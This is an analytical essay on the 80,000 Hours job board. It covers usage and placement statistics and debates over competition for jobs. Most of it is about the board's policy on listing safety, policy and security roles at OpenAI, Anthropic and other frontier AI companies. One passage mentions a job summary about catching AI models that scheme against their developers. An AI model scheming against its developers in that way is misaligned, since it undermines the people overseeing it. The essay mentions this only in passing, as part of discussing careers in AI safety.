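| 2021 | 3,212 | 221,906 | 69 |
| 2022 | 4,317 | 431,602 | 100 |
| 2023 | 5,210 | 781,381 | 150 |
| 2024 | 5,498 | 961,519 | 175 |

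The number of vacancies on the board tripled between 2020 and 2024, while clicks rose more than sixfold, so each vacancy got about twice as many clicks. The team missed its target for clicks in the last quarter of 2025 after putting its effort into the user portal instead.

Placements are a better measure than clicks, because a click commits the user to nothing. By mid-2025, 80,000 Hours knew of 142 people who had found a job or other opportunity on the board during 2024, and another 40 so far in 2025. The 2024 figure works out to one known placement for about every 39 vacancies published that year. 80,000 Hours thinks the true number of placements may be up to three times as high, because it often learns of them late or never. Even tripled, the 2024 figure would be only one placement for about every 13 vacancies.

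Besides jobs, these placements include volunteer positions, contract work, scholarships and fellowships. Among these, 80,000 Hours is particularly excited about MATS, which pairs aspiring AI safety researchers with mentors, and the Horizon Fellowship, which places people with technical expertise in US policy roles. Both can lead to a career in AI safety or policy, but fellows still have to find a permanent job afterwards.

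In a survey reported in March 2026, 80,000 Hours asked 91 organisations how useful the board was for finding candidates. It learned of about 181 placements it hadn't known about, some of which may date from earlier years. Among the 45 organisations that gave usable answers, people from the board made up about 20.8% of top candidates. The median satisfaction score was 8 out of 10, the same as in 2024, although more weak applicants were now coming from the board.

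A website that supplies a fifth of an employer's best candidates is probably useful to that employer. But only about half the organisations gave usable answers on this point, and those that had hired through the board may have been more willing to answer.

The survey also can't show what would have happened without the board. Some people would have found the vacancy on the employer's own site, and in other cases the employer might have hired someone almost as good. The headhunting team uses a stricter test, counting only cases in which an employer hired someone it wasn't otherwise considering and who hadn't applied another way. It counted 15 in the first half of 2025. The board has far more placements, but 80,000 Hours has published no comparable figure for it. It could easily start by asking new recruits whether they had seen the job anywhere else.

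### More applicants than openings

In February 2026, Nick asked in *80,000 Hours says we need more people* why people with excellent credentials still struggled to find work on supposedly neglected problems. Nick wrote that every role on the board seemed to attract hundreds of strong applicants, and asked why organisations didn't create more jobs if the problems were so urgent and they had money.

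Barnes replied the same day that applicants often have great credentials but lack the particular skills, or the knowledge of AI safety or effective altruism, that a role requires. He also said that an organisation can need more people without having the managers to absorb them. He added that competition is especially fierce at EA organisations, and that many impactful jobs are elsewhere.

Nick replied that employers with 300 good applicants can wait for a perfect fit, whereas technology companies in the pandemic hired quickly and trained people because they needed them. He asked why, if managers were the bottleneck, employers didn't spend more on management and training. Another reader compared 80,000 Hours to a restaurant that advertises a dish all over the city and runs out after 50 customers. The reader argued that the advertisement might be accurate, but the people who crossed town for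 nothing wouldn't come back.

Independent evidence supports Barnes's point about managers. *Any recommendation to the juniors on where/how to gain career capital* quotes a summary of 23 interviews with hiring managers, research leads and funders, which concludes that AI safety organisations lack senior researchers to supervise junior ones. This makes the organisations extremely selective and shuts out promising people. The shortage also supports Nick's complaint, because if supervisors are scarce, encouraging more junior people to apply will mostly increase competition for each job. The rise in clicks per vacancy suggests that competition may already have increased.

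In another thread, *Is EA still 'talent-constrained'?*, a member of 80,000 Hours' staff said the board listed 715 jobs and bet that many potentially impactful ones got few or no applications from readers of the forum. That may well be true, but those jobs could still have plenty of applicants from elsewhere.

Barnes has estimated that more than 80% of senior hires in the EA movement happen without a public advertisement. A board of public vacancies can't help with those, so experienced people are better off also asking for introductions and adding themselves to the headhunting database.

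The only detailed figures on the board's junior roles are about biosecurity. Barnes counted 287 biosecurity roles posted in 2025, of which 113 (39%) were labelled only entry-level or junior. One job-seeker replied that many apparently junior openings were part-time projects or required a master's or PhD, leaving perhaps five to ten entry-level positions at any time that a young person without a PhD could compete for. Another reader suggested checking how much experience the people hired had. 80,000 Hours could ask employers that in its next survey, along with how many people applied for each role.

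## Whether to list jobs at AI companies

If a frontier AI company advertises a research job with "safety" in the title, the advertisement often doesn't make clear whether the person hired would reduce the risks from AI, make the company's models more powerful, or mainly help the company look responsible. The job board's staff have to judge this for themselves.

In June 2026, Effective Altruism's *Opportunities Board*, the CEA board that 80,000 Hours helps to supply, listed an OpenAI job called "Researcher, Recursive Self-Improvement Safety". In recursive self-improvement, AI systems build better AI systems, which in turn build better ones. The job summary mentioned "frameworks for safe, scalable AI self-improvement", which could easily include helping the models improve themselves. In August, the board carried a post with the same title, but the summary described overseeing and auditing AI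 systems and catching models that scheme against their developers. That sounds much more like safety work, but the job may not have changed, because OpenAI doesn't necessarily write the summaries.

### Judging the role and not the employer

A listing endorses only the role, so a low opinion of OpenAI doesn't by itself rule out listing a job there. 80,000 Hours argues that large organisations employ people to do good, bad and neutral things, and that it would be too hasty to ignore them all. A job at a harmful organisation could still be worth taking if the work itself does a lot of good, or if the person could make the organisation less harmful or learn skills for later.

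80,000 Hours thinks it is almost never right to take a job that directly causes a lot of harm "for the greater good". It also thinks that a job at a harmful organisation should be significantly better than the person's other options, since working there might corrupt their values or signal support for the harm. Staff reviewing a vacancy can judge whether the job directly causes a lot of harm, but they can't judge whether it is significantly better than each reader's other options, because they don't know what those are.

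### How the policy tightened

In May 2023 Remmelt Ellen, a critic of the AI companies, emailed 80,000 Hours about jobs it was listing at OpenAI and Anthropic. Several had no obvious connection to safety, including an IT support job at OpenAI and a product manager job at Anthropic that involved prototyping new products. Ellen also wanted the listings to warn applicants about the companies' part in the race to build more powerful models. Staff took down one listing and sent him articles defending the others. When he criticised the articles, staff mostly stopped replying, according to his account a year later in the comments on Raemon's *80,000 hours should remove OpenAI from the Job Board* (2024).

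In June 2023, Benjamin Hilton set out 80,000 Hours' position in *Should you work at a leading AI lab*. He counted these companies among the best places to gain career capital for work on AI, but warned that some roles could do substantial harm. Ellen made his complaint public in February 2024. Hilton replied that the core reason for listing the jobs was that working at one of the companies, "even in non-safety roles", could be the best step for some readers.

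That policy lasted only a few more months for OpenAI. In spring 2024 several senior safety staff resigned, and Barnes then cut the OpenAI listings to information security and direct safety work. In July he said these were a small percentage of the jobs the company advertised, and that the board had previously included roles that seemed "more tangentially safety-related". Ellen objected, rightly, that this understated the change, since Hilton had defended listing jobs outside safety altogether. Ellen also complained that the board still had 33 jobs at Anthropic.

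By 2025 the restriction applied to frontier AI companies generally. Barnes wrote that the policy was "to not post capabilities roles at the frontier companies", and invited readers to report any listings that were safety jobs in name only.

### The case for delisting OpenAI

On 3 July 2024 Raemon asked 80,000 Hours to remove every OpenAI job from the board, and other EA organisations to do the same. Raemon would have preferred no Anthropic jobs either, but thought the case against them was less clear. The argument rested on OpenAI's conduct:

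- OpenAI had promised 20% of its computing power at the time to its superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI much smarter than people. Raemon wrote that the team got nowhere near that much, and that OpenAI disbanded it when Jan Leike left.
- OpenAI had made widespread use of agreements that stopped people criticising the company or revealing that they had signed. Outsiders therefore couldn't take the silence of former employees as a good sign.
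- Leike, Daniel Kokotajlo and other former employees had said that OpenAI did not seem on course to handle AGI safely.
- Helen Toner, a former board member, had accused the chief executive, Sam Altman, of misleading the board, including about safety processes.

Barnes replied within two hours and accepted much of this. He agreed that OpenAI had been manipulative, and he had lost confidence that it would prioritise preventing an existential catastrophe. He still thought the remaining listings were good opportunities.

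His argument is most convincing for information security, where it doesn't depend on trusting OpenAI. Even a reckless company wants to keep its models from competitors, and the world is safer if the models don't leak. Raemon called the position reasonable but weakly disagreed, preferring to put pressure on OpenAI and let it find its own security staff.

Barnes is less convincing on research. He thought talented people should do safety work at OpenAI even if they lacked political power there and came second to capabilities work. But OpenAI's broken promise of computing power suggests a worse problem than low status. Rebecca, another commenter, pointed out that researchers without enough computing power may be unable to do the basics of their job and would struggle to build career capital.

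Raemon also argued that a job board is the wrong way to recruit for such a place. Someone might do good at OpenAI if they could tell useful safety research from capabilities work, get on with the leadership and keep their own moral judgement under pressure. Raemon thought even most committed effective altruists couldn't do this, and that the few who could would already know people at the company and wouldn't need an advertisement.

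Barnes pointed to a note on each OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind listing that linked to Hilton's article, and offered to improve it. Another commenter, Elizabeth, then asked who would do good safety work at OpenAI but needed 80,000 Hours to tell them about the job, given how famous the company is. Barnes did not answer in the thread. Jeff Kaufman, who had defended the board's general approach, said he wasn't convinced such a person existed. Elizabeth left security specialists out of her question because they might not think of applying to OpenAI, which is another reason to treat security and research jobs differently.

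Raemon wanted OpenAI to have a way to return, but only through actions that required sacrifice. Raemon would have reassessed the company if Altman had left, but an apology from Altman or a new safety team would not have been enough.

### One job, read two ways

Raemon asked how Barnes would notice if OpenAI labelled an ordinary job "alignment" (getting AI systems to do what people intend). Raemon's example was a research post in OpenAI's Alignment Science team. The duties included writing code to train models, running experiments, building interfaces and finding new ways to use language models in alignment research. OpenAI also wanted applicants keen to "push the frontiers" of what these models could do. Raemon thought there was a 60% chance that the job was closer to a capabilities role with a token mention of alignment.

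Barnes gave more weight to the team description at the top of the advertisement. OpenAI wrote that the team was looking for ways to keep AI systems following human intent even when people could no longer supervise them directly. Given that aim, the coding and experiments looked fine to him. He increasingly judged jobs by their team. He was happy for people to join Alignment Science or Preparedness, which tracks catastrophic risks, but was more cautious about Safety Systems, where safety work might blend into product work. He wouldn't give a probability that the job was mislabelled, but he didn't expect the team descriptions to be "straightforward lies".

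Raemon replied that OpenAI didn't have to be lying. A team studying current models might learn how to control far more capable ones. It might also sincerely expect to learn this and be wrong, or do the work mainly for publicity. An outsider would struggle to tell these cases apart, so trusting the description solves only part of the problem.

Barnes said it would count against listing a team's jobs if the team published no relevant safety research within about a year or if its stated goal became less focused on safety. He would also change his mind about Alignment Science if its research didn't match its description.

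Outsiders can partly apply these tests by reading a team's papers and comparing old and new versions of its web page. It is much harder to tell whether the research makes AI safer. 80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023), the current version of Hilton's article, gives the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains models using people's judgements of their answers. The technique helps developers control models, but it has arguably also sped up the whole field. A year is also a long time to keep recommending a team that isn't doing what it promised. In addition, a security team may have good reasons to publish nothing.

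The superalignment team shows another gap in Barnes's tests. Its stated goal was what he would want, but it reportedly lacked computing power. The tests would have caught this only if the shortage had stopped the team from publishing. A better test would be to ask current and recent employees whether they have what they need. 80,000 Hours is well placed to do this because its advisors know many people in the field, though agreements like OpenAI's could keep some employees quiet.

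### Warnings on the listings

The discussion did change what job-seekers saw beside OpenAI's vacancies:

| Date | Main points of the note on OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Before 5 July 2024 | A "leading" company with teams on alignment, policy and security; in the news over its safety work |
| 5 July 2024 | 80,000 Hours recommends specific positions, and not necessarily others |
| 8 August 2024 | 80,000 Hours "posts" specific opportunities; links to concerns about doing harm and about OpenAI's HR practices |
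| March 2026 | 80,000 Hours has concerns about OpenAI's safety record and recommends almost none of its roles |

Peter Barnett had called the first version misleading because it gave far too positive an impression. Raemon found the July version "pretty insufficient" but better. Nearly three weeks after that change, Linda Linsefors couldn't find the disclaimer and argued that it should be obvious to anyone skimming the page.

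The August version was better received. Raemon called it an improvement, and Neel Nanda called it a great update but disagreed with Barnes's choice of link, a Washington Post article about clauses that discouraged staff from talking to regulators. Nanda thought a friend considering OpenAI more urgently needed to know that the company had threatened to take back stock worth millions of dollars that people had already earned.

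Other critics doubted that any note could work. Owen Cotton-Barratt argued that readers take a listing as an endorsement because 80,000 Hours does basically endorse many of the employers on the board. He suggested one section for organisations it was happy to endorse and another for everything else, preferably under a different name. He said he would reconsider if a survey found that fewer than 10% of users saw listings as endorsements. Such a survey would cost little, but the board's "Handpicked" heading makes such a low figure unlikely.

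Oliver Habryka wanted 80,000 Hours to keep recommending whatever it thought best but be much blunter about employers, like a rating agency that is willing to give bad ratings. His draft compared taking a job at OpenAI to taking one at a tobacco company in the hope of reducing the harm. Cotton-Barratt preferred a more courteous tone, partly because harsh public language can turn small disputes into large ones. Habryka has the better argument about tone, because a job-seeker deciding whether to spend years at a company needs a frank opinion of it. 80,000 Hours later became franker about employers.

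### Safety jobs as cover

The psychologist Geoffrey Miller objected in 2025 that even the safety jobs seemed to exist for public relations and had no real influence on how fast the companies advanced. He also said he had seen the board list dozens of jobs at OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and others, including some in capabilities and lobbying. Barnes asked which ones he considered capabilities work. Miller named none and replied that he saw no serious reason to think anyone could keep superintelligent AI aligned over the long term. If nobody can, he argued, all safety research at these companies gives false reassurance and encourages them to continue.

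That conclusion depends on a premise many safety researchers reject, but someone who thinks alignment is possible could still worry that safety teams shield companies from criticism. Commenting on Raemon's post a year earlier, Miller had argued that effective altruists should stigmatise the whole industry, to reduce its funding and make it embarrassing to work there. That would be hard to do while advertising its jobs. Ben Millwood doubted that OpenAI cared whether the board listed it, and Raemon agreed that the community had no bargaining power. But Miller's plan could work even if OpenAI doesn't care, because it depends on talented people thinking less of working there. A listing from a careers service they trust probably has the opposite effect.

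The usual reply is that the company will fill the job anyway, so it is better if the person hired worries about safety. A commenter, JackM, made this argument to both Raemon and Miller. Raemon thought one more person joining OpenAI was close to neutral but slightly harmful, because the company was good at hiring competent people and moving them into capabilities work.

80,000 Hours itself rejects JackM's argument as a defence of harmful work. Someone who gets an offer would probably do the job better than the next candidate, which is bad if the job is harmful. High salaries and fast hiring also suggest that the companies are short of talent, so another good recruit lets them do more work in total. For a real safety job, the same reasoning favours hiring the best person available. Staff therefore can't use JackM's argument to decide whether a job belongs on the board, because they first have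 to decide whether the work is good.

One person may make little difference at an AI company, for good or harm. *Several promising software engineers have asked me*, a forum post about joining a frontier lab, argues that one more researcher would barely improve the odds of a good outcome. An anonymous expert quoted by 80,000 Hours similarly defended taking a capabilities job. About 6,000 authors attended the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2021, so the expert reasoned that one more would add only 1/6,000, while the skills and connections gained could do much more for safety. 80,000 Hours is wary of this argument because people can use it to justify unethical actions, but doesn't reject it completely. The job board is stricter and excludes capabilities jobs at frontier companies, whatever a person might learn in them.

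### Listings and advice in 2026

In March 2026, OpenAI's page on the 80,000 Hours job board listed 30 open roles, all in safety, policy or security. 80,000 Hours explained that OpenAI might create AGI within a decade, in which case safety and security work there could be extremely important. It suggested that anyone who got an offer contact 80,000 Hours for advice.

On 24 November 2026, 80,000 Hours' *Anthropic* page listed 38 roles in the same three categories, slightly more than Ellen complained about in 2024. The warning beside them was harsher than anything Barnes agreed to in 2024. In it, 80,000 Hours described the frontier companies as speeding towards recursive self-improvement and "gambling with our future". It told readers to take a safety role at one only if they had a confident case that it would do more for safety than their other options, and had discussed that case with others.

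The policy jobs remain a weak point. 80,000 Hours thinks governance staff at AI companies often do useful work, but admits that these staff help their employer shape the rules for itself and its competitors. An outsider would find it hard to tell such a job from the lobbying Miller objected to.

80,000 Hours has been slower to update its longer advice. In May 2024, the first drawback listed in its *Should you work at a leading AI company?* was that jobs could be extremely competitive. A rewrite that August put the risk of contributing to extreme harm first. It advised readers to avoid most jobs at these companies, including sales, HR and communications, unless they felt "awesome" about the company as a force for good. It advised those who did join to keep friends outside the company and be financially ready to quit. It also suggested alternatives, such as the UK AI Security Institute and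 METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities.

In September 2026 the article still had the verdict "it's complicated", a list of leading companies from summer 2024 and a suggestion that powerful general AI might be a few decades away. It also still recommended the companies as a source of career capital, especially for people early in their careers. According to the warning on the Anthropic page, applicants should have a confident case about safety, which a young engineer going there mainly to learn may not have. Someone who reads only the article could easily think 80,000 Hours is keener on these jobs than it now is.

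The article also has a disclosure that should appear beside the job listings. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Coefficient Giving, 80,000 Hours' largest funder, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, who owns equity in both Anthropic and OpenAI. 80,000 Hours mentions this in a footnote about one of Karnofsky's essays, but not on the page where people look for jobs at Anthropic.
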